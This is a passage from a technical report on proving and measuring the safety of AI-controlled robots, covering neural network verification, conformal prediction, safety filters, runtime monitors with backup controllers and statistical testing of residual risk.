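The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets closest to robotics, along with the largest network in the competition.

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
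| Turn advice to prevent aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image recognition by small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object recognition with a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image recognition by VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. The safety certificates hold for every state in a bounded region, but the tasks have only two to six state variables. Each of the 18 proofs for VGG-16 covers small changes to one photograph, and some allow only a single pixel to change. In the indoor set, the proofs show that the network still names an object correctly if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera moves when a motor starts.

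The traffic sign results are the least encouraging for carmakers. No tool proved any property in this set, and for 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that the network misread.

Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers of that set had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the set is a poor test of whether a tool reports false proofs. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the robot's computer rounds its results. To address the bugs in the long term, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

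### The gap to robot models

Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into motion. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16, and π₀, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion. OpenVLA is over 90,000 times larger than the small transformers on which the winning tool left 77 of 200 problems undecided. This comparison is more relevant than the one with VGG-16 because vision-language-action models are also transformers.

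One limit on verification is memory, because standard tools have to hold a network's weights and the matrices for the bounds on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques used to train large models so that the weights and matrices can be spread over several processors. Even with more memory, the bounds still grow looser with each layer and the number of cases still multiplies.

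Language models form the core of most vision-language-action models, but verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) therefore applied verification to models of up to about 2 billion parameters only one layer at a time. Each layer's guarantee depends on an assumption about what inputs the earlier layers can pass to it. The study also found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced one word with a synonym. No one could prove that a robot is robust to rewording if it reacts this way to "cup" and "mug".

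*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for certifying that tiny changes to the numbers representing a text won't change the next word GPT-2 predicts. The method covers the whole model, which has 124 million parameters. When the researchers doubled the calculated error bounds as a safety margin, the method certified 40% of 50 samples, and attacks and random sampling found no false certificates. When they multiplied the bounds by 1.5 instead, it certified 54%, but some of those certificates were false. Because the researchers chose the margin by testing, the results with doubled bounds are good evidence that the certificates are correct, but not a proof.

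Even a perfect verifier needs a precisely stated property to check. It is easy to specify that no pixel changes by more than 1%, but nobody can specify the set of all images in which a child is about to step in front of the robot. Proofs about models that take raw images as input therefore usually cover small disturbances around known pictures, while the failures that worry engineers most come from pictures unlike any they have.

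### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a network of any size because it only requires running the network, not analysing it. The robot makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and uses the most frequent answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the noisy copies as a group, so it cannot change an answer that has a large majority.

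Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the decision can withstand:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower limit on the probability of the winning answer (p must be above one half), and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

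The limit p comes from a finite number of noisy copies, so it holds only with a chosen confidence. If the model labels all 1,000 copies "stop sign", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 3.81σ, so using a hundred times as many copies extends it by little more than half. Adding more noise also extends the radius, but makes the images harder to recognise.

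On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A disturbance of that size, spread equally across all 150,528 values in an image, changes each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and uses 1,000 copies for each, it has to run its network 10,000 times a second, which is hardly practical for a network with billions of parameters.

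### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a set of possible outcomes with a stated miss rate, and it can be applied to models of any size. Two tools in the 2026 competition include it for probabilistic verification. The developers of one, NNV, say it works better on large networks than their exact methods do.

Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. An engineer collects n past predictions and measures how far each was from the pedestrian's actual position. They choose a miss rate α and take the kth smallest error, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 past errors and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. For each new prediction, the robot draws a circle of radius q around the predicted position and treats the whole circle as occupied.

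The guarantee is

P(the new outcome lies in its prediction set) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the n past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The proof takes two sentences. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors (assuming no ties). It therefore has one of the 90 lowest ranks, and falls within q, with probability 90%. Nothing in the argument depends on how the model works or whether it is any good, although a poor model will produce large circles.

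The probability in this guarantee is an average over both the new case and the past cases the engineer happened to collect. For any one collection of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. An engineer who wants a PAC bound, with at least 90% coverage at 95% confidence, has to use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

Like the residual risk, the miss rate is an average over all situations. If 95% of pedestrians walk and 5% run, circles that cover 94.7% of the walkers and none of the runners still cover 90% of pedestrians overall. Statisticians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual situation without further assumptions about the data. Engineers can calibrate separately for walkers and runners, but each group then needs its own past cases, and the dangerous groups tend to have the fewest.

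The guarantee also fails when the environment changes. If all 99 cases come from dry summer days, a pedestrian slipping on ice is not exchangeable with them, and the formula no longer limits the miss rate. Successive predictions from the same walk are not exchangeable either, because one error makes a similar error a moment later more likely. The usual solution is to count each whole run as one case, which leaves far fewer cases.

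Conformal prediction does not avoid the curse of rarity either. A miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 past cases. With fewer, the only valid prediction set contains every possible outcome. Because a miss does not always lead to a failure, engineers can accept a far higher miss rate than failure rate, but they must then show how often a miss leads to a failure.

### Building safety into the model

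He and colleagues list several ways to make the model itself safer. Only one, an output layer that enforces a constraint, provides a proof by design. The simplest such layer replaces any speed command above 1.5 metres per second with 1.5. More complex layers replace a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one, and the model can be trained with the layer in place. The proof is short even for a large network because it concerns only the last step, but it covers only what the layer can calculate from its inputs. A layer can ensure that the robot drives slowly when the estimated distance to a person is short, but if the camera has missed the person, the layer applies the rule to a wrong distance. Filters outside the model, which override its commands, have the same weakness.

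In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each training example that causes the largest error, and the model then learns to handle that change. The improvement can be measured, but it is not a proof of safety, because the search may miss a worse change. He and colleagues note that models remain vulnerable to inputs altered in this way even after safety training.

In a variant called certified training, the model learns to reduce the upper bound that a verifier would calculate. The resulting networks are much easier to verify, so a verifier can then prove individual answers. The competition includes six image classifiers of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, one classifier labeled 83.5% of the test images correctly. It was both correct and provably stable on 66.0% of them when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255. With changes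 of up to 8/255 allowed, the corresponding network was correct on only 57.2% and provably so on 35.5%. Using that second network would not make a robot safer, because it misreads about four pictures in ten.

Training on human safety judgements uses examples that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, such as heating a metal bowl in a microwave. It can reduce dangers that no one could express as a formula, and its benefit is again found by measurement. That benefit depends on which situations the examples cover, and people's judgements can conflict.

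In self-checking, the model reviews its proposed action against written rules and revises it if necessary. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) tested this kind of rule on situations drawn partly from hospital injury reports. With the best set of rules, the models' judgements of what a robot should do agreed with people's in 84.3% of cases. This is a measured improvement over models without rules, but the models still disagreed with people in about one case in six. If nobody measures how often self-checking fails, it provides neither a proof nor a reliable improvement, because whatever made the model overlook a danger may also make it approve the plan.

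### Safety training and failure detectors for robot models

*SafeVLA* (Borong Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first large experiments in safety training for vision-language-action models. A simulated household robot had to find and fetch objects. The researchers gave dangerous behaviour, such as colliding with furniture, a danger score. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the model to finish tasks while keeping its expected danger score below a limit. A penalty grew whenever the score was above the limit, so the model could not make up for collisions by fetching more objects.

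Compared with the best earlier method, the total cost fell by about 84%, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. If a robot's failure rate were one in 1,000, a similar reduction in failures would lower it to about one in 6,000. Getting from one in 1,000 to one in a million would take nearly four such reductions. Training aimed to keep the cost under a limit but did not guarantee that the finished model would stay under it, and the tests took place in simulation.

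A failure detector leaves the model unchanged and raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. *SAFE*, by Gu and colleagues (2025), describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers recorded successful and failed runs and used them to train a small network that turns the activity at each moment into a failure score. They tested it with OpenVLA, π₀ and a variant of π₀, in simulation and on real robots. The detector also worked on tasks it had not seen in training, which suggests that failures in different tasks produce similar activity inside the model.

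The researchers used conformal prediction to choose the score at which the alarm goes off, and calibrated it on successful runs. This limits how often a successful run causes a false alarm, but not how often the detector misses a failure, which is the rate a safety proof needs. To bound the miss rate in the same way, engineers would have to calibrate on failed runs. These are plentiful in a laboratory where robots often drop things, but become scarce as the robot approaches the safety level to be proved.

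### Certifying the training data

A model that learns by imitation tends to copy any unsafe behavior in its examples. In *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026), Haroon and Fleming prove a limit on the share of unsafe runs in the training data for offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from recorded runs.

First, a network learns to score safety from pairs of short clips, each pair labelled only with which clip is safer. The network then scores every recorded run. Someone judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs exceeded a fixed limit on dangerous behaviour. A statistical test uses these judgements to look for a score threshold above which at most 25% of runs are unsafe. If the test finds one, the procedure issues a certificate, and the robot's model learns to imitate the runs above the threshold. Otherwise, the procedure issues no certificate and falls back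 on a cautious selection of runs. The probability of issuing a false certificate is at most 10%.

The procedure issued a certificate on 4 of 15 simulated tasks in the main experiment, and on 6 of 20 when the researchers added another set of tasks. Certification is difficult with only 200 judgements. The strictest threshold keeps the top 15% of runs, so only about 30 judgements apply to runs above it, and no more than four of those runs may be unsafe. For a limit of 5% unsafe runs, even 30 safe runs out of 30 would not be enough, because a selection with 5% unsafe runs would produce that result about one time in five. In the experiments, the procedure never issued a certificate with a 5% limit and almost never did with a 10% limit. More judgements help only if the recordings contain a safe enough group of runs and the scores can identify it.

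The 10% limit on false certificates applies to the probability that the procedure issues a certificate and that the certificate is false, not to the share of issued certificates that are false. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and all of those certificates were false. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting a certificate together with an estimate of how often the procedure would issue one.

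Clean data did help. The trained models kept their average cost within the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, including most of those without a certificate. When the researchers retrained a stronger learning method on the certified selections, all 36 runs stayed within the budget. The same method had exceeded the budget by nearly half on two of the four tasks when it learned from all the data.

The certificate covers the data, not the behaviour of the model trained on it. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, below the limit of 25%, yet the trained model had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. The researchers also tested the trained models directly. Across all 15 tasks, they estimated a 22.4% probability that a run exceeds its budget, compared with 62.7% for models that had imitated all the recordings.

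## Limiting the robot's motion

Engineers can also leave the AI model as it is and restrict what its commands do. A safety filter is a program that runs between the model and the motors. It passes on harmless commands and changes those that would lead to danger. To prove that a filter works, engineers need a model of how the robot moves and how its surroundings can change, but they don't have to analyse the neural network. The same filter can therefore work with a network with billions of parameters or a person using a joystick.

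### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, gives a number for every state of the robot, where the state includes its position and speed and those of nearby objects. The number is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and κ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set h is zero and may not fall at all, so a robot that starts inside the set stays there. If the AI model's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that meets it.

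Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at speed v, the wall is d metres away, and the brakes can slow the robot by at most a = 2 metres per second every second (2 m/s²). An emergency stop takes v²/(2a) metres, so the engineer chooses

h = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If u is the commanded acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a. With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

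u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

The table shows what happens at 2 metres per second if the AI model asks the robot to speed up by 1 m/s².

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² | Speed up by 1 m/s², as requested |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | Keep the same speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | Brake at half strength |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Brake at full strength |

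Full braking meets the condition whenever h is not negative, so the filter always has at least one command it can permit. This is why h has to include the stopping distance. If h were only the distance to the wall, it would still be positive half a metre away, where a robot moving at 2 metres per second can no longer stop in time.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can brake at a rate of at least a. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², a robot that is 1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s will hit it at about 1.4 m/s, although the filter classifies this state as safe. The engineer can assume the lower value, but the robot then has to allow twice the stopping distance on dry floors too.

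Because computers issue commands at intervals, many filters instead require h after each step to be at least γ times its value before the step, with γ between 0 and 1. An invariant set is a set that a system never leaves, and a barrier certificate is a function that proves a set is invariant.

### Reachable sets and a planned stop

Unlike walls, people move, and nobody can write a formula for what a person will do next. Engineers can instead calculate the reachable set, which contains every state a system can reach within a given time. If no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, then after 0.3 seconds a hand must be within 48 centimetres of where it started.

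*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a filter for robot arms called SARA shield. In every control cycle, the filter plans one short step of the intended motion followed by a complete stop. It then calculates all the space that the arm and the person could each occupy until the stop is complete. The arm takes the step only if the two regions don't overlap. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the filter verified earlier. Because the arm starts at rest and every step it takes is followed by a verified stop, it always has a safe stop available.

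Keeping the regions apart would prevent any work that involves touching, so SARA shield also allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is too low to injure the person. The energy limit depends on whether the arm could trap a body part against a table or another part of the robot. For an edged tool, the limit for a forearm is 0.375 joules if the forearm can move away and 0.02 joules if it can't. With an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42 and 10 centimetres per second. The filter uses reachable sets to rule out trapping whenever it can, so the arm rarely has to slow to the lower speed.

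The researchers tested the limits for trapped body parts on a real arm with a certified measuring device. They made five measurements for each of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its force limit. As a statistical test, this result would only support a failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. A stronger claim has to rest on the proof, which assumes that:

- the system measures the person's position with a limited error and delay;
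- no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second;
- the arm follows its planned path with a limited error;
- the person does not actively move into a harmful contact.

The numbers in these assumptions determine which scenarios are in the verified region Ω. A later paper from the same line of research takes a maximum speed of 2.0 metres per second from the same industrial standard, so a hand moving at 1.8 metres per second would be inside Ω under that assumption but outside it under the earlier one.

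That later paper, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026), replaces laboratory motion tracking with cameras. It uses a neural network to predict where the person's joints will be and conformal prediction to put a sphere around each prediction. The resulting regions have less than a seventh of the volume of regions based on the maximum speed, so the arm has to stop less often. If an image or movement looks too different from the training data, the system uses its earlier predictions instead.

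The researchers bounded the probability of a dangerous failure at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. Few robots with learned perception have a bound below one in a million per hour, but this one holds only under the researchers' test distribution, in which the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour within the arm's reach. If the risk is proportional to that time, the bound would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for someone who works within reach continuously. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present.

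### Monitors with a backup controller

These filters correct a command or stop the robot. A monitor can instead hand control to a second, simpler controller. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a general form of this arrangement, called Simplex. A high-performance controller, which may contain neural networks, normally runs the machine. The designers work out a recovery region, the set of states from which a simple, carefully verified controller can always keep the machine safe. When the machine reaches the edge of that region, the simple controller takes over. In the braking example, the recovery region is every state in which h is at least zero, and the simple controller applies the brakes fully.

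The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The backup has to be simple because verification takes so much work. The operating system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to verify it.

On an aircraft, the backup can rely on fairly simple sensors. A self-driving car has to recognise what is on the road before it can decide whether to brake, and recognition is usually the least reliable part of the system. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor for such a car should be verifiable, avoid braking without good reason, and still catch nearly every real danger. They doubt that a conventional monitor can do all three. For example, a simple monitor that reacts to every reflection from a laser scanner would brake for falling snow, and one that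 ignores small reflections might miss a motorcycle. A program that can tell snow from a motorcycle would probably be too complex to verify.

Their alternative, certified control, lets the vehicle drive on only if the main system gives the monitor a set of laser readings that together show a clear path. The sensor signs each reading digitally, so the main system cannot alter it. The monitor only has to check that the readings are genuine and close enough together to rule out an obstacle above a certain size, which is much simpler than finding the right readings. The researchers formally verified a checker of this kind and tried the approach on a race car. The guarantee still depends on working sensors and brakes, and it does not cover obstacles small enough to fit between the readings.

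### Fitting a certificate to random samples

The proofs so far need a mathematical model of the robot's motion. When nobody can write one, engineers can fit a barrier certificate to examples of what the robot does. They can then use the scenario approach to work out how far to trust the result.

The engineer chooses a formula for h with m adjustable numbers, collects N random samples, and has a computer adjust the numbers until h meets the barrier condition in every sample. If the fitting problem is convex, which roughly means that the computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one, at most m samples determine the solution. The rest could be left out without changing it, so they serve as tests that the certificate has passed. With

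N ≥ (2/α) × (ln(1/δ) + m),

the certificate fails on a new sample with probability at most α, and this PAC bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. The formula resembles the rule for tests without a failure, but with an extra charge for every adjustable number, because a more flexible formula can fit the samples by chance.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, apply this to machines whose motion is partly random. Each sample consists of a random state in the safe set and the state that follows it. If the computer finds a certificate, the guarantee is that for all but a fraction α₁ of the states, the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at most α₂. The required number of samples is

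N ≥ 2/(α₁α₂) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

The product α₁α₂ appears because if more than a fraction α₁ of states each had a failure probability above α₂, a random sample would fail with probability above α₁α₂, which the scenario approach has ruled out. The extra 1 counts an additional number that measures how far the best certificate is from meeting the condition.

With α₁ = α₂ = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and m = 20, the formula gives 20,000 × (13.8 + 21), or about 696,000 samples. The number grows quickly as the limits become stricter.

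| α₁ and α₂ | α₁α₂ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 28,000 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 696,000 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 70 million |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 7 billion |

As with ordinary testing, confidence is cheap by comparison. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ adds only 20% to the number of samples.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine mathematical systems with two to seven variables, with α₁ = α₂ = 0.05. It produced certificates for five, in less than a second each. No certificate of this kind exists for one of the other four, because some disturbances push the system out of the safe set. The researchers checked one certificate by simulating a billion steps, and the system never left the safe set.

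Engineers can get a stronger guarantee from the same number of states if they can restart the machine from each state many times, as they can in a simulator. With 1,000 states and one random disturbance for each, the method guaranteed that, for at least 80% of states, the next step would be safe with a probability of at least 80%. With ten disturbances for each state, the guaranteed probability of a safe next step rose to 96%.

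Wu and colleagues argue that the method suits complicated machines because the number of samples depends on m, the number of adjustable numbers in the formula, and not on the number of variables. But in their experiments, m doubled with every additional variable, from 4 with two variables to 128 with seven. With 20 variables, m would be over a million for the same type of formula, and the method would need about 840 million samples, even at the 5% level. An engineer can choose a formula with a smaller m, but it may then be too simple to fit.

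### From one step to an hour

With α₁ = α₂ = 0.01, the chance that a randomly drawn state leads out of the safe set at the next step is at most 10⁻⁴. A robot that takes ten steps a second makes 36,000 steps in an hour. The union bound, which adds up the probabilities of all the steps, reaches 1 after about 17 minutes and 3.6 after an hour. A bound of 1 or more is useless, because no probability can be greater than 1.

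The union bound is cautious, but a less cautious calculation still gives a high risk of failure. If every step actually had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, independently of the others, the robot would have only a 2.7% chance of getting through an hour without failing. Each step would need a limit of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to bring the sum for a ten-minute scenario down to one in a million. With m = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this would take about 420 billion samples.

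Adding up the steps also assumes that the robot meets states as often as they occur in the samples. Wu and colleagues draw states evenly from the whole safe set and treat the result as a measure of how much of the set is safe. But a warehouse robot that passes through the same narrow door every minute may spend far more than 1% of its time in the 1% of states that the guarantee leaves out. The method also works with other distributions, so engineers could draw states from recorded operation instead, as long as the robot's operation doesn't change afterwards.

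Probabilistic model checking can give a better estimate of the risk over an hour if engineers know the probability of each step from one state to another. Suppose a robot's sensor has a 0.1% chance of becoming blocked at each step and, once blocked, a 90% chance of clearing at each step. Each step with a blocked sensor causes a collision with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and there are no collisions otherwise. The sensor is then blocked about 0.11% of the time, and the risk over an hour is about 0.4%. Using the worst state's probability for every step would have given 3.6 again. If engineers don't know these probabilities, they can use statistical model checking, which estimates the risk by running a simulator many times and counting failures.

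Sampling complete runs instead of single steps avoids having to add up the risk of each step. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) did this for two simulated machines, a four-legged robot (Ant) and a cart that balances a pole (CartPole). They collected 1,000 runs of each trained policy, the part of the AI model that chooses actions. They fitted two barrier certificates to these runs, one strict and one generous, which gave a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a run breaks a safety rule. They then trained the policy further on situations between the two certificates, where its safety was uncertain.

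| Machine | Bounds before further training | After targeted training | After the same amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

Targeted training clearly helped, but a policy that may break a rule in 15% or 18% of runs is nowhere near safe enough for a robot among people. Showing much lower rates would take more runs, because even 1,000 runs without a violation cannot support a limit below about 0.7% at the 99.9% confidence used here. The formula for these limits is too optimistic. With one adjustable number and no violations, it gives a limit of exactly zero, while the theorem Prashant and Easwaran derive it from gives 0.7%. This error matters most for very safe robots. The guarantee also assumes that runs in use resemble runs in training.

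### Trials on real robots

Researchers have tried filters on many real robots, but most of the trials were short. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a person steered a humanoid robot's hand towards an obstacle, and the filter redirected the hand in all four runs. Four runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below 53%.

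*Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) reports a harder test of an arm among fixed obstacles, in which the researchers deliberately sent commands that would have caused collisions. The filter kept the whole arm clear of the obstacles without holding it nearly still. The arm travelled back and forth between two points more than 25 times in under four minutes.

A robot must react quickly to avoid moving obstacles. In *Layered Safety* (2026), researchers rolled up to three balls at a four-legged robot at up to 1.5 metres per second. A filter that planned ahead reacted too slowly, and a fast filter without planning chose less efficient movements. The robot avoided the balls most often when it combined the two filters. The combination also worked on a humanoid robot, and it enabled the four-legged robot to avoid a pedestrian and a chasing dog.

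Some filters use a neural network as the barrier function, and the network is again difficult to verify. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes such a filter on a delivery robot among pedestrians. In one run the function briefly became negative, meaning the robot had left the supposedly safe set, and only an extra safety distance prevented a collision. The paper also reports that a small drone flew among five moving obstacles without a collision, but presents this as a demonstration, not statistical evidence.

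Many trials also avoid the problem of sensing. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), one recent filter for humanoid robots gets obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset, and another assumes that the shapes of the surroundings are known. These trials are evidence that the filters can steer a robot around obstacles when given their positions, but the trials don't measure how often the robot's own cameras would miss an obstacle.

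### The cost in usefulness

A safety limit also has to be judged by how much work it allows, because the safest robot is one that never moves. Thumm and colleagues made 30 recordings of six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and tightening screws, then simulated an arm working in the same space under different safety methods. They measured efficiency as the distance the arm covered along its path, relative to the distance covered by an arm with no safety limits. The figures are for a blunt tool.

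| Safety method | Efficiency | Proved safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when a person is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment that prevents contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when a person is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

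A simple rule can be both less useful and less safe. The fixed speed limit of 0.25 metres per second cuts the arm's work by more than half, and a sharp tool can still injure someone at that speed. With more detailed knowledge of the person's position and the possible contacts, the arm could work faster and still have a safety proof. On a real arm with a person working beside it, SARA shield reached 93.7% efficiency, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. The extra calculations took 0.41 milliseconds per cycle on average, well within the real arm's 6-millisecond cycle.

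A filter can also push a robot into situations that were absent from its learned policy's training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three simulated tasks with an obstacle moving across the table. The robot completed 91% of its attempts without a filter, but only 4% with a control barrier function that moved the arm aside. The paper's own filter uses reachable sets to slow or stop the arm without moving it off its intended path. With this filter, the robot completed 69% of attempts when no contact was allowed and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. The policy received no direct information about speed, so slowing the arm did not make the policy's inputs unusual.

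In trials with people, which included taking objects from a moving hand and feeding someone with a fork, the success rate was 37 percentage points higher with path-following braking than with reactive filters. The result shows that a filter and a learned policy have to suit each other, not that barrier functions are always a poor choice. A policy trained together with its filter might do better.

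Stopping can also be unsafe. A drone can't stop its rotors in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. In 1,000 simulated attempts, a filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. Another filter ensured that the robot could reach the far side but not that it could stay upright afterwards, so the robot often crossed and then failed. The most successful filter changed any command that would have made a safe crossing, a safe landing or safety after landing impossible. The robot also made the jump in reality.

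### Checking the variables that matter most

The curse of dimensionality also affects reachable sets. The four-legged robot in the jumping experiment, for example, has 36 state variables. Engineers therefore try to verify only the few quantities that matter most for safety, such as distance and speed, and add a margin to cover the influence of the rest. This makes the proof feasible, but they must also show that the margin is large enough.

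In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) use sampling to do this for Interfuser, a complete self-driving system. They describe each simulated traffic scenario by 12 numbers, including the speed of another vehicle, the fog and the height of the sun. They train a small neural network on simulated drives to predict how close the car will come to other road users. They then compare its predictions with about 1,600 randomly chosen drives and take the largest error as a margin. The scenario approach guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the error on a new drive has at most a 1% probability of exceeding this margin. A verification tool then checks whether the predicted distance minus the margin is at least 0.2 metres for every combination of the 12 numbers. The tool can handle this because the network has only two hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

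If the proof fails, the method finds the variable that most influences the predictions, splits its range in half and tries the proof again on each half. In one emergency braking scenario, this variable was the height of the sun. Before the split, the margin was 8.21 metres, so the proof would have succeeded only if the network predicted a distance of more than 8.4 metres everywhere. After the split, the margin in one half fell to 1.32 metres, and the proof succeeded there.

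A large margin can also reveal faults that a count of collisions misses. Li and colleagues found that Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road because it detected a red light that was far ahead or did not exist. These stops look like caution in a collision test, but they made the car's behaviour too irregular for the small network to predict.

The method found no collisions or near misses in five of the scenarios it examined, and Interfuser was unsafe in the others. For those five, the guarantee still allows failures in up to one drive out of 100. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 16 million simulated drives for the comparison alone.

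## Measuring the risk that remains in the whole system

A robot with a verified model and a safety filter can still fail in some scenarios. Testers bound this risk by running the complete robot many times, usually in a simulator, and accounting for differences between simulation and reality.

Counting failures alone requires about 3/θ runs without a failure. Several statistical methods can reduce that number, but each depends on extra knowledge of how the robot fails.

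### When some tests fail

Suppose that k out of n independent tests end in failure. For each possible failure rate, a tester can calculate the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. If that probability is below δ, the rate is too high to fit the result, and the tester rejects it. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the highest rate that the tester does not reject:

upper limit = the largest q for which P(at most k failures in n tests | failure rate q) ≥ δ.

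When k = 0, the probability is (1 − q)ⁿ, which gives the familiar rule for tests without a failure. The table shows the limits after a million tests.

| Failures in a million tests | Upper limit at 95% confidence, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 118 |

With five failures, the limit is about twice the observed rate. With 100, it is only 18% higher.

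Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, note that most common formulas for such intervals do not guarantee the stated confidence. The Clopper–Pearson limit does, and no other method can improve on it without adding randomness of its own. The number of runs needed does not depend on how complicated the robot is, so a robot hand with 20 joints takes no more runs than a cart on a rail.

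### Measuring how bad each run was

A count of failures doesn't show how close the other runs came to failing. Testers can keep this information by recording a number for each run, such as the highest force a robot arm exerted on a person. The value at risk at level τ, a measure borrowed from finance, is the force that a fraction τ of runs do not exceed.

Testers bound it with the calculation used for a PAC bound in conformal prediction, taking the kth smallest of the n results as the bound. They choose the smallest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability τ is below k with probability at least 1 − δ. For τ = 90% and 95% confidence (δ = 5%), 100 runs give k = 96, which corresponds to the fifth-highest force measured. The testers can then state with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs stay at or below that force.

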